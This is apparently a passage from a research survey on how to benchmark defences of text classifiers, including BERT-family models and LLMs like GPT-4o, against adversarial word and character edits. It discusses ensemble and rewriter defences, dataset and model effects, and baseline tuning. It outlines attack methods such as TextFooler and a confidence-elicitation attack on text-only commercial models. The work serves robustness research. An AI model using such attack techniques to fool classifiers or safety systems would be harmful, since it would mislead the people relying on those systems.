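Randomised ensembles do most of their computation after training. At Li and colleagues' settings of 100 copies of each text for AG News and 16 for IMDB, the classifier processes about 4,400 words for an average news item and 3,300 for an average review. FreeLB++ processes each text once. On a plot of score against number of copies, RanMASK is off the AG News frontier under TextFooler because FreeLB++ scores higher with a single copy. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK is on the frontier because it has the highest score.

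Certifying a prediction costs more than making one. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 random copies per text, because the vote on a sample only estimates the true vote. To allow for this, the lead has to exceed 2Q by a further

2 × √((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n)

where n is the number of copies, C the number of classes and δ the accepted risk of a false certificate, which they set at 1%. For two classes, the extra margin is about 0.05 with 5,000 copies and 0.81 with 16. An ensemble of 16 can classify a review perfectly well, but could certify it only if the vote was nearly unanimous and Q was very small.

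Training happens once but prediction happens for every text, so which defence takes less computing time depends on how many texts the classifier will handle. Wang and Lin trained on 6,920 SST2 texts for four passes. If a training step takes as long as three predictions, PGD's extra training takes as long as about 440,000 predictions. An ensemble of 100 copies makes 99 extra predictions per text, so it reaches that total after about 4,400 texts. A paper should therefore report training time and prediction time separately, along with the hardware, so that readers can work out the total for their own workload.

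### Defences that rewrite the text

Some newer defences use a language model to rewrite each text before it reaches the classifier. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes ATINTER, a rewriter trained to turn TextFooler's altered texts back into the originals. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, which retrains part of the classifier.

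ATINTER's robustness depended heavily on the size of its rewriter and the data used to train it. On SST2, average accuracy under five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger rewriter was about 27 times the size of the BERT classifier it protected. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 73.0% when the rewriter had trained on attacked news items, but 30.8% when it had trained on attacked film reviews. The method was the same each time, so a single score for ATINTER is hard to interpret without the rewriter's size and training data.

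*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to paraphrase each text, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label becomes the prediction. With RoBERTa as the classifier on AG News, this raised accuracy on TextFooler's texts from 4.7% to 79.1%, while ATINTER reached 24.2%. But the team prepared the altered texts against the classifier alone and rewrote them afterwards. The result shows how many finished attacks the rewriter can repair, which is an easier test than letting the attacker query the whole system.

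Jiang and colleagues also trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites, and these still reached 74.0%. The small models greatly reduce the running cost, but they still rely on knowledge from GPT-4o. This prior knowledge is very hard to match across defences. GPT-4o needs no synonym list because it has learned from a vast amount of text, which may include public test sets such as AG News.

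A rewriter may even do the classifier's job. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) includes the classification task in the rewriter's prompt and asks the rewriter to change attacked sentences so that they receive the correct label, which it has to work out itself. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, to protect GPT-3.5. In one film review, DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie", on the grounds that the rest of the review was positive. The fair baseline for such a defence is to ask the rewriting model for the label directly. If that model does as well alone, the robustness comes from using a better classifier.

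Guan and colleagues compare their method only with no defence, and say it is too slow for real-time use at high volume. For defences like this, the number of classifier runs is a poor measure of the computation required. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that chatbot defences that made models write more text also took longer and used more energy. Evaluators should therefore report how much text the rewriter reads and writes, along with the time per prediction.

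## Datasets and underlying models

A defence that leads on one dataset can rank near the bottom on another, even when the same team runs the same attack on both. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler for ten of the defences in Li and colleagues' benchmark. It leaves out their own FreeLB++, which came first on both datasets, and includes InfoBERT, another form of adversarial training on word vectors.

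| Defence | AG News | Rank | IMDB | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with attacked texts | 38.6% | 1 | 19.0% | 9= |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 2 | 22.0% | 6 |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 3 | 19.0% | 9= |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 4= | 39.5% | 1 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 4= | 19.2% | 8 |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 6 | 29.4% | 2 |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% | 7 | 28.2% | 3 |
| DNE | 28.7% | 8 | 28.0% | 4 |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 9 | 19.4% | 7 |
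| PGD | 24.8% | 10 | 26.0% | 5 |
| None | 19.1% | – | 10.3% | – |

Augmentation ranks first on AG News but joint last on IMDB, where SAFER ranks first, so the recommendation of a paper that used only one of these datasets would depend on which it chose. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.41, meaning that defences that did well on one dataset tended to do worse on the other. The correlation is −0.28 under TextBugger and 0.27 under BERT-Attack. With only ten defences, none of these figures is clearly different from zero, but they give no reason to expect a ranking on AG News to hold on IMDB.

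### What separates the two datasets

Li and colleagues suggest that models are less robust on IMDB because its texts are longer, which gives the attacker more edits to choose from. If an attacker changes m of a text's L words and has K alternatives for each, the number of possible versions is

C(L, m) × K^m

where C(L, m) is the number of ways to pick m words out of L. Under the benchmark's limits, this comes to about 10^33 versions of an average news item and 10^64 versions of an average film review. TextFooler tries only a tiny fraction of either, so the practical advantage of a long text is that it has more words to look for weak points in.

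Length doesn't explain everything, though. *LBA* reports results for TextFooler against BERT on four datasets, with a higher query limit for longer texts. The last column is the average share of words changed multiplied by the average length.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Attack success rate | Share of words changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment, 2 classes | 20 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 3 |
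| AG News | news topic, 4 classes | 43 | 55.9% | 14.4% | 6 |
| Yelp | sentiment, 2 classes | 152 | 80.1% | 8.3% | 13 |
| IMDB | sentiment, 2 classes | 215 | 75.0% | 5.4% | 12 |

AG News was the hardest to attack, although its texts are twice as long as those in MR. Its query limit was slightly tighter than the others relative to the number of queries TextFooler usually needs, which may explain some of the difference. Having four classes probably doesn't, because it gives the attacker three wrong labels to aim for instead of one. A more likely reason is that the topic of a news item shows in names and technical terms, which have far fewer synonyms than the adjectives that often convey a review's sentiment.

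Evidence can also be redundant, with several parts of a text supporting its label. TextFooler had to change about four times as many words in an IMDB review as in an MR sentence, though the changed words were a smaller share of the text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) shows a similar effect with random typing errors. When 20% of characters were wrong, a small language model changed 28% of its answers on HANS, a set of short inference problems, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, where enough clinical signs survived to support the answer.

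Redundancy should help defences that hide or replace words, because the remaining words still support the label. SAFER's rise from 31.8% to 39.5% fits this explanation, but RanMASK's fall from 37.9% to 22.0% doesn't.

The benchmark can't settle the question because the experiments on the two datasets differed in more than their texts. On IMDB, the attacker could alter a smaller share of the words, and the randomised ensembles used 16 copies instead of 100. Noisier scores can mislead an attack, so SAFER may have gained from fewer copies, but RanMASK had the same reduction and did worse, so noise doesn't fully explain the results. FreeLB++ also took 30 training steps on one dataset and 10 on the other.

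An evaluator could separate these causes by changing one at a time. Running AG News with 16 copies would show the effect of ensemble size. Cutting film reviews to 44 words, and keeping only those whose sentiment is still clear to readers, would test the effect of length. Using only two of the four news categories would test the effect of the number of classes.

### The same defence on another underlying model

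Wang and Lin changed the underlying model while keeping the datasets, attacks and training settings the same. The table shows accuracy on MR under TextFooler. It omits the two temperature methods, which scored highest with every model, but their gains may come largely from disrupting the attack's search.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
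| PGD | 12.9% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| FreeLB | 6.7% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| TA-VAT | 8.3% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Flooding-X | 5.4% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Label smoothing | 13.6% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 11.1% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 11.8% |

PGD more than triples BERT's score, barely changes RoBERTa's and BGE-M3's, and nearly halves DeBERTa's. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern recurs across datasets. On SST2, MR, MRPC and SciTail, BERT gained the most from PGD each time, with an average gain of 6.1 points, while RoBERTa gained an average of 0.05 and DeBERTa lost 1.9.

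One possible reason is that Wang and Lin used the defaults from Li and colleagues' BERT experiments throughout, including the same maximum shift of the word vectors. The underlying models have different word vectors, so a shift of the same size may disturb one model much more than another.

Augmentation can also help one model and not another. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that trains the network to represent attacked texts much as it represents the originals, and compares it with several others on MR. Augmentation with TextFooler's examples lowered BERT's accuracy under that attack from 13.8% to 11.8% but raised RoBERTa's from 12.0% to 21.4%. SemRoDe did best with both models, gaining 25 points with BERT and 43 with RoBERTa. FreeLB++, which had gained more than 30 points on each of Li and colleagues' datasets, gained only 2.6 with BERT on MR. The two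 studies also used different attack limits and training settings, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference.

Comparing defences across different underlying models can therefore mislead. In Wang and Lin's results, DeBERTa with no defence scores higher on MR than BERT with FreeLB or TA-VAT. A paper that tested its own method on DeBERTa but took baseline scores from earlier work with BERT could report an improvement that came entirely from using DeBERTa.

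The cap on changed words can also affect which underlying model looks most robust. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) counts successful attacks by the number of words they changed. Successful attacks that changed one to three words were most common against a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions), then BERT, then RoBERTa. For those that changed four or more, the order was reversed, because the stronger models often required more changes. A cap of three words would therefore exclude many of the attacks that worked on RoBERTa and exaggerate its advantage.

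### Sentence pairs and multiple choice

In sentence-pair tasks, the label depends on how two texts relate, so a small edit is more likely to change the correct label than it is in a film review. In SciTail, for example, the classifier decides whether one sentence supports another. Replacing "dog" with "animal" rarely affects a review's sentiment, but a sentence about an animal doesn't support a claim about a dog. A word-similarity rule that works well for reviews may therefore let through more invalid edits on sentence pairs.

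Each question in CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has five possible answers. The model scores each answer separately and picks the one with the highest score, so an attack has to make a wrong answer score higher than the right one. The table shows how TextFooler's performance against undefended RoBERTa differed across these tasks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
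|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.8% | 7.8% | 91.7% | 89 |
| MRPC | 87.0% | 6.1% | 93.0% | 164 |
| SciTail | 93.6% | 42.8% | 54.3% | 102 |
| SIQA | 71.2% | 58.0% | 18.6% | 16 |
| CSQA | 59.9% | 48.2% | 19.4% | 12 |

RoBERTa looks far more robust on CSQA than on SST2, although its accuracy before the attack is far lower on CSQA. TextFooler averages 12 queries on CSQA and uses one per word just to rank the words, which leaves few for trying replacements. The high robustness score is therefore probably due at least as much to the short search as to the model's robustness.

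SciTail's high score also seems to depend on the attack. Under TextBugger, RoBERTa's accuracy is almost the same on SciTail (31.7%) as on SST2 (31.5%). TextAttack's default version of TextFooler edits only the hypothesis in inference tasks, while its version of TextBugger has no such restriction. If the restriction applied in these experiments, TextFooler could change fewer words on SciTail. MRPC, where the classifier judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, has no hypothesis, and TextFooler succeeded on nearly every example there.

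An attack this limited also separates the defences poorly. On CSQA, all eight defences and the undefended model fall between 46.8% and 50.9%. Training at a temperature of 10 adds 38 points to RoBERTa's score on SST2 but less than one on CSQA. Multiple-choice tasks are worth including, but they need an attack with more room to search, for example one that also edits the wrong answers, with a check that they remain wrong.

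### One score for several datasets

Readers want a single ranking, so papers combine results across datasets, and how they combine them can change which defence ranks first. The table shows three ways of combining Wang and Lin's RoBERTa results under TextFooler on all six datasets, again excluding the temperature methods.

| Defence | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean performance drop rate | Mean rank |
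|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label smoothing | 33.6% | 55.5% | 2.75 |
| Label smoothing | 32.6% | 56.6% | 2.25 |
| TA-VAT | 30.4% | 59.2% | 2.33 |
| FreeLB | 28.4% | 61.7% | 3.83 |
| PGD | 28.3% | 61.3% | 4.67 |
| Flooding-X | 27.8% | 61.7% | 5.17 |

Adversarial label smoothing comes first by mean accuracy and third by mean rank. Its lead in mean accuracy depends on SST2. Without that dataset, ordinary label smoothing would lead by 36.8% to 35.7%. A raw mean doesn't show this dependence, and it doesn't separate a high score due to the defence from one that the undefended model already had, as on SIQA.

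The performance drop rate, like the attack success rate, can penalise a model for being more accurate. FreeLB had higher clean accuracy than PGD on every dataset and slightly higher mean accuracy under attack, but its mean drop rate was worse. A drop of 19% on CSQA also counts as a sign of robustness under this metric, even if the attack barely searched.

Mean rank stops one dataset from dominating, but it ignores margins. The two-point gap between first and last place on CSQA counts the same as the 18-point gap on SST2. Ranks also depend on which other defences are in the table. Removing Flooding-X would improve TA-VAT's mean rank to 2.17 and move it ahead of label smoothing.

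No formula avoids all these problems, so benchmarks should always publish the scores for each dataset. As a summary, the mean gain over the same undefended model is easier to interpret than a raw mean, especially alongside the number of datasets on which the defence helped. Recalculating the result with each dataset left out in turn shows whether it depends on a single dataset. Very similar datasets, such as SST2 and MR, should share the weight of one dataset, or film-review sentences will count twice.

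### Generative models as classifiers

Wang and Lin left out generative models, which classify a text by writing an answer to a prompt, mainly because of their low clean accuracy. On MR, Llama3-8B classified 83.8% of texts correctly and Phi3-3.8B 81.6%, compared with 85.6% for BERT. The gap was wider on MRPC, where Llama3-8B scored 76.9%, Phi3-3.8B 74.0% and BERT 84.4%. But their comparison also includes earlier results for ChatGPT-3.5, which scored 98% on SST2, compared with 95.2% for DeBERTa, when its prompt contained five worked examples.

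This objection no longer holds for larger models on sentiment. *LBA* reports that GPT-4o's clean accuracy is 91.5% on MR, slightly above the best trained classifier in either benchmark, and 93.3% on IMDB, about level with the best. On a sentiment task without worked examples, *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports 93.0% for GPT-5 and 89.0% for Llama 3.2, but only 73.0% for the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The objection therefore still applies to very small models. It may also apply to AG News, where GPT-4o reached 89.4% and BERT 94.5%. A trained classifier learns where the dataset separates business from technology news, for example, while a prompted model has to guess.

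Measurements of how well these models resist attack vary widely. In one test in *LBA*, the attacker saw only labels and had 50 queries per MR sentence or 200 per Yelp review. The attack success rate on MR was 90.7% against BERT and 71.7% against GPT-4o. On Yelp it was 97.1% and 50.7%. The attacks changed between 20% and 33% of the words in the MR sentences that fooled GPT-4o, and average similarity to the original was below 0.79, under the 0.84 that Li and colleagues require. When volunteers labelled MR texts altered to fool BERT, they gave the original label only 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack. Some of the answers counted as GPT-4o's errors were probably correct too.

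In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far lower rates with stricter checks. They attacked the decision model Jev, which returns a choice or a probability instead of text, and kept only edits that language-model reviewers judged to preserve the correct answer. Synonym edits overturned 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, rewritten sentences 8.0% and character edits 24.1%. Repeating the unmodified questions produced errors only 0.17% of the time. The character attack needed a median of 578 queries to succeed, so a test with a small query limit would have missed many of its successes.

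In the same altered texts, synonym edits overturned 3% to 10% of eight open models' correct decisions, and character edits overturned 7% to 13%. These are minimum figures, because Hu and colleagues searched for edits only against Jev. The comparison of clean accuracy favours Jev, which scored 92.9%, because its own stable answers served as the reference labels for 586 of the 862 questions. However, three other language-model agents agreed with nearly all of those labels.

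Character edits also did more damage than synonym swaps in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which concerns judging long answers to questions. Texts altered to fool ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, lowered GPT-4o's performance by 9% to 10% when DeepWordBug edited characters and by about 3% when TextFooler swapped synonyms. The attacks never queried GPT-4o, so a direct attack could do more harm. On question answering, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that two attacks overturned 24.2% and 9.0% of GPT-4o's correct answers. A benchmark of generative models that tested only synonym swaps would probably make them look more robust than they are.

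As with BERT and its relatives, the choice of model matters, and accuracy on clean text is a poor basis for choosing. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests to digital assistants. The most accurate, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost almost nine times as much accuracy to random typing errors as the similar Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that typing errors changed 16.0% of answers from a 0.8-billion-parameter model but 8.0% from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same series. *LANTERN* (2026), which compares models from different developers, finds no clear link between size and robustness. Differences in training may outweigh size when models come from different families.

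A model's settings can change how much perturbed text lowers its accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), random keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 9.3 points in standard mode and 14.7 points when it reasoned at greater length. An evaluator should therefore treat the model version, prompt and reasoning setting as parts of the underlying model, and keep them the same with and without a defence.

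Access to the model is a bigger obstacle than clean accuracy, because TextFooler needs confidence scores and many commercial models return only text. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get round this by asking the model for several guesses and its confidence in each, from "lowest" to "highest". They convert the replies into points for each label and treat a label's share of the points as its probability. The attack then replaces up to five words, keeping each replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label. These estimates guide the search, but the attack's strength depends on how accurately the model reports its confidence, which can also differ between the models in a comparison.

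Many defences, including PGD, FreeLB and label smoothing, change how a network is trained, so a researcher can't apply them to a model available only through a commercial service. The researcher can still rewrite the input or vote over altered copies of it, so a closed model can serve as the underlying model for those two defences. For defences that change training, it can only provide a comparison with a different, undefended classifier.

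## How well the baselines are tuned

Every defence that changes training has settings that researchers must choose beforehand, such as how far adversarial training may shift the word vectors. Researchers have more incentive to find good settings for their own method than for the baselines, the existing methods they compare it with. A new defence can therefore rank first partly because the baselines were run with poor settings.

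### FreeLB with a wider search

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) designed FreeLB to make language models more accurate on ordinary text, and explicitly set aside its security benefits. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They chose its settings for accuracy on ordinary text, so there was no reason to expect the same settings to protect best against attacks.

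PGD trains only on the final shift that its search finds, while FreeLB also trains on the smaller shifts it passes through on the way:

minimise over θ the average of: (1/K) × Σ max over δ_t in I_t of L(f_θ(X + δ_t), y), summed from t = 0 to K − 1

Here K is the number of search steps, and I_t contains every shift that the search could reach in t steps without exceeding the norm limit ε. (The norm of a shift is its length.) Both methods update the shift by the same rule:

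δ_{t+1} = Π(δ_t + α × g_t / ‖g_t‖)

The gradient g_t gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and Π shortens any shift longer than ε. Dividing the gradient by its own length leaves an arrow of length 1, so one step can lengthen the shift by at most α. Shortening it obviously can't make it longer. After t steps, therefore:

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + t × α

A norm limit larger than the right-hand side has no effect. Above that value, only more steps, larger steps or a larger starting shift can widen the search.

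Li and colleagues varied the norm limit on AG News, with these results:

| Norm limit | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

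Raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler and added 15 points to FreeLB's. Removing the limit had no further effect, as the bound implies if the search never gets that far. The ranking of the two methods under TextFooler also depends on the limit. FreeLB leads by almost nine points at 0.01, but PGD leads by more than seven at 0.1.

In the main benchmark, PGD scored 24.8% under TextFooler on AG News, the lowest of the eleven defences. A score of 45.2% would have put it second. (That figure may be a misprint. The attack success rate published beside it is 55.3%, which would leave at most 44.7% of the texts correct, and more probably about 42.5%. PGD would still have come second.)

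Li and colleagues then removed the limit and varied the number of steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD. They suggest that a short search explores too little of the space around each text, while a very long one produces shifts that no longer resemble the original. They call FreeLB without the limit FreeLB++. With 30 steps, it reached 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, 13.6 points more than RanMASK, which appeared two years after FreeLB. With new settings, the older method beat its successors under TextFooler, but not under BERT-Attack.

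Part of the gain may come from comparison with a weak baseline. Li and colleagues cite FreeLB for the usual norm limit of 0.01, but Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, used that value only for a task about what pronouns refer to. For the other eight GLUE tasks, they used limits from 0.15 to 0.6. FreeLB's 31.6% in the main benchmark is closest to the result with a limit of 0.01, so the benchmark may have restricted FreeLB more tightly than Zhu and colleagues usually did.

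The lead over similar methods is also hard to interpret. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Rao (2025) notes that FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT all use only three steps by default. Li and colleagues report a wider search for PGD and FreeLB but not for the other two. PGD and FreeLB performed almost equally under TextFooler once the limit was removed, so TA-VAT and InfoBERT might have gained just as much. It is unclear how much tuning the baselines received, because the paper says both that the baseline settings come entirely from the original papers and that all settings were tuned on a development set.

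### What the later benchmark tuned

Wang and Lin ran PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT with the default settings of Li and colleagues' software, which are a starting shift of 0.05, five steps of 0.03 and a norm limit of 1. The shift can therefore never exceed 0.2 (0.05 + 5 × 0.03), so the limit has no effect. FreeLB with a limit that never applies is the same method as FreeLB++, so they effectively tested FreeLB++ with five steps, although it is not among their listed defences. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unmodified texts was highest with five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30.

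How far a search can go depends on the size of its steps as well as their number. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, used ten steps, but the steps were so small that their search covered a shorter distance than Wang and Lin's. The last row of this table shows what 30 steps would allow with Wang and Lin's other settings.

| Experiment | Starting shift, at most | Step size | Steps | Norm limit | Largest possible shift |
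|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Zhu and Rao | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Wang and Lin | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Same, with 30 steps | 0.05 | 0.03 | 30 | 1 | 0.95 |

The original FreeLB could reach its limit in only two steps because its random starting shift could already be as long as the limit. These distances are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different underlying models with different word vectors.

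Adversarial training may therefore be stronger than Wang and Lin's results suggest. FreeLB added only two points to BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST2, and a search nearly five times as wide might add more. However, Formento, Feng and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.6 points from FreeLB++ with BERT on MR, a dataset very similar to SST2, which is some evidence that a wider search would add little. The case for a wider search was already well known, since the abstract of *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) opens with it. Running FreeLB on SST2 with 5, 10 and 30 steps would largely show whether it helps.

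Label smoothing received more tuning in the same benchmark. Wang and Lin tried five smoothing coefficients, from 0.1 to 0.5, for both the ordinary and the adversarial version. They don't say whether they chose the coefficient by clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. If they used accuracy under attack, label smoothing had an advantage over adversarial training, which ran with one set of search settings throughout. High-temperature training used a temperature of 10 on every dataset, but Wang and Lin also report how other temperatures performed under the benchmark's two attacks.

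### Flooding-X in three papers

Flooding-X had the best results in the paper that introduced it and some of the worst in Wang and Lin's benchmark. It builds on flooding, which replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is a fixed number called the flood level. Suppose b is 0.05. A loss of 0.08 stays the same, so training proceeds normally. If the loss drops to 0.03, the formula gives 0.07, and the only way to reduce that is to let J rise again. The loss therefore hovers around 0.05, which discourages the model from memorising its training data.

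Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, found that flooding made BERT more robust, but that small changes in the flood level could make a large difference. Their version estimates a suitable level during training. It checks whether an update that lowers the loss on one batch of texts also tends to lower it on the others. When this stops being true, the model has begun to overfit, and the training loss at that point gives the flood level. (The paper contradicts itself about whether a positive or negative value of this measure indicates overfitting, which makes the method harder to reproduce.)

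The three papers all tested BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, with very different results.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Rao | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts available | about 67,000 | about 67,000 | 6,920 |
| No defence | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Flooding at a fixed level | 26.4% | 4.1% to 7.5% | – |
| Flooding-X | 34.9% | – | 11.6% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best adversarial training method on this dataset was TA-VAT, at 19.6%. They gave each adversarial training method five steps, as a compromise between computation and performance. For flooding at a fixed level, they searched in increments of 0.01 and reported the best result on each dataset. They ran no comparable search for the adversarial training baselines.

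Zhu and Rao tried three flood levels taken from the Flooding-X paper. Accuracy under TextFooler was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1%, compared with 7.0% without flooding, and they concluded that flooding alone does not help. Wang and Lin explain Flooding-X's poor results by citing Zhu and Rao as having found flooding techniques ineffective for robustness. That is accurate for flooding alone, which is how Wang and Lin used it. But Zhu and Rao mainly propose combining flooding with adversarial training, and their abstract reports that the combination improves robustness.

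Their results under TextFooler support this only in part. The flood level was 0.1 throughout.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa, AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| TA-VAT | 14.6% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |

Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT a little and made TA-VAT worse on both datasets. When Zhu and Rao attacked the word vectors with PGD instead of editing the text, flooding improved robustness for all three methods.

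Flooding-X also did better in Wang and Lin's tests than their summary suggests. They say it consistently underperforms, but with BERT it raised accuracy under TextFooler on all four of the datasets they tested, by 4.2 points on average, compared with 4.1 for FreeLB. It lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points with RoBERTa and 1.2 with DeBERTa. Liu and colleagues had developed and tested it only with BERT.

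The length of training may explain much of the remaining gap. Flooding does nothing until the loss first falls to the flood level, and Liu and colleagues saw robustness climb steeply from the seventh of ten epochs (passes through the training data). Wang and Lin trained for four epochs on about a tenth as many texts, so their models processed roughly 4% as many examples. That may have been too few for flooding to have its full effect, although Liu and colleagues also found that it worked better on smaller datasets. Wang and Lin list no flood level among their settings. Anyone repeating the test should report the level and check that the training loss reached it.

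### Selecting settings on clean or attacked texts

Developers usually train a model with several settings and keep the version that does best on validation data, which are labelled texts kept out of both training and the final test. Wang and Lin chose each learning rate, which controls the size of updates to the model, by accuracy on clean (unmodified) validation texts. Choosing a defence's settings this way can produce a much less robust model. If Li and colleagues had chosen FreeLB's norm limit by clean accuracy, they would have picked 0.1, which gave 36.1% accuracy under TextFooler. With a limit of 1, clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower, but accuracy under TextFooler was almost ten points higher.

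Selecting by accuracy under attack avoids this, but the best setting then depends on the attack. For FreeLB, the best limit in the sweep was 1 under TextFooler and 0.01 under BERT-Attack. A defence tuned against TextFooler and then tested with TextFooler has some of the advantage of one trained on TextFooler's examples. FreeLB++ probably benefited from this, because Li and colleagues examined the effect of its step count under the same three attacks they used in the benchmark.

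It would be fairer to tune every defence against one shared attack and keep other attacks for the final test. The tuning attack also needs the temperature check, because otherwise tuning may select settings that merely disrupt the attack, as happened with DDi-AT. Tuning can still include a condition on clean accuracy, such as excluding any setting that lowers it by more than one point.

The same choice arises when deciding how long to train. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when image classifiers were trained adversarially, their error under attack on test images fell at first and then rose, even as error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Researchers had often trained for as long as possible, because ordinary image classifiers tend to keep improving on test images the longer they train.

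Rice and colleagues found that PGD matched TRADES, a newer defence, when both could stop training early. On CIFAR-10, PGD's error under attack was 43.2% at its best point in training and 51.4% at the end. The 43.4% reported for TRADES came from a model saved partway through training, so it looked like a large improvement when compared with PGD's final error. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. With early stopping, PGD matched nearly all the recent improvements they examined.

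Choosing when to stop training by looking at test results leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing with a validation set of 1,000 images taken from the training data. With a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, only slightly above the 46.7% they got by choosing with the test set. Early stopping based on attacked validation images has since become standard, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). That paper also found that early stopping matters less with plenty of data. The best model came at about epoch 87 of 400 with the original images alone, but at the end of training when 20 million generated images were added.

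Language models can overfit in a similar way. Zhu and Rao trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. The loss on training texts with shifted word vectors fell to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on test texts with shifted word vectors kept rising. But resistance to such shifts doesn't always carry over to edited text, as the results for TA-VAT with flooding show. An evaluator should therefore run a text attack on validation texts at several points in training and apply the same stopping rule to every defence. Liu and colleagues compared every method at its tenth epoch, which may have favoured flooding because flooding is designed to prevent overfitting.

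### Giving each defence the same effort

Using identical settings for every defence can make a comparison unfair, because a value that suits one method may not suit another. Zhu and Rao gave all three adversarial training methods ten steps. InfoBERT scored 6.3% on SST-2, less than BERT with no defence, and they suggest that the fixed number of steps may be the reason.

A better approach is to give each defence the same budget for finding its own settings, measured either in trials (complete training runs with different settings) or in computing time. The same experiment can look fair by one measure and unfair by the other. If Wang and Lin tried every smoothing coefficient with each of their three learning rates, label smoothing had 15 trials while PGD and FreeLB had three each. But on SST2 with RoBERTa, PGD takes 6.3 times as long as normal training, and label smoothing only 1.1 times as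 long. PGD's three trials would then have taken as long as about 19 normal training runs, compared with 16.5 for label smoothing and about eight for FreeLB. Label smoothing would therefore have had more trials than either of the others, but slightly less computing time than PGD.

Readers can judge such differences better if a paper shows how each defence's score depends on the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to calculate this from trials that a team has already run, provided it chose the settings at random. The expected best score after n trials is

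E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below v, or strictly below it. The bracket is the probability that v is the best of n random draws.

Suppose a team tries four settings for each of two defences and measures validation accuracy under attack. Defence A scores 10%, 12%, 14% and 24%, while defence B scores 16%, 17%, 18% and 19%. With two draws, the probability that A's best score is 24% is 1 − (3/4)² = 44%. The full calculation gives these expected best scores:

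| Trials | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 17.5% |
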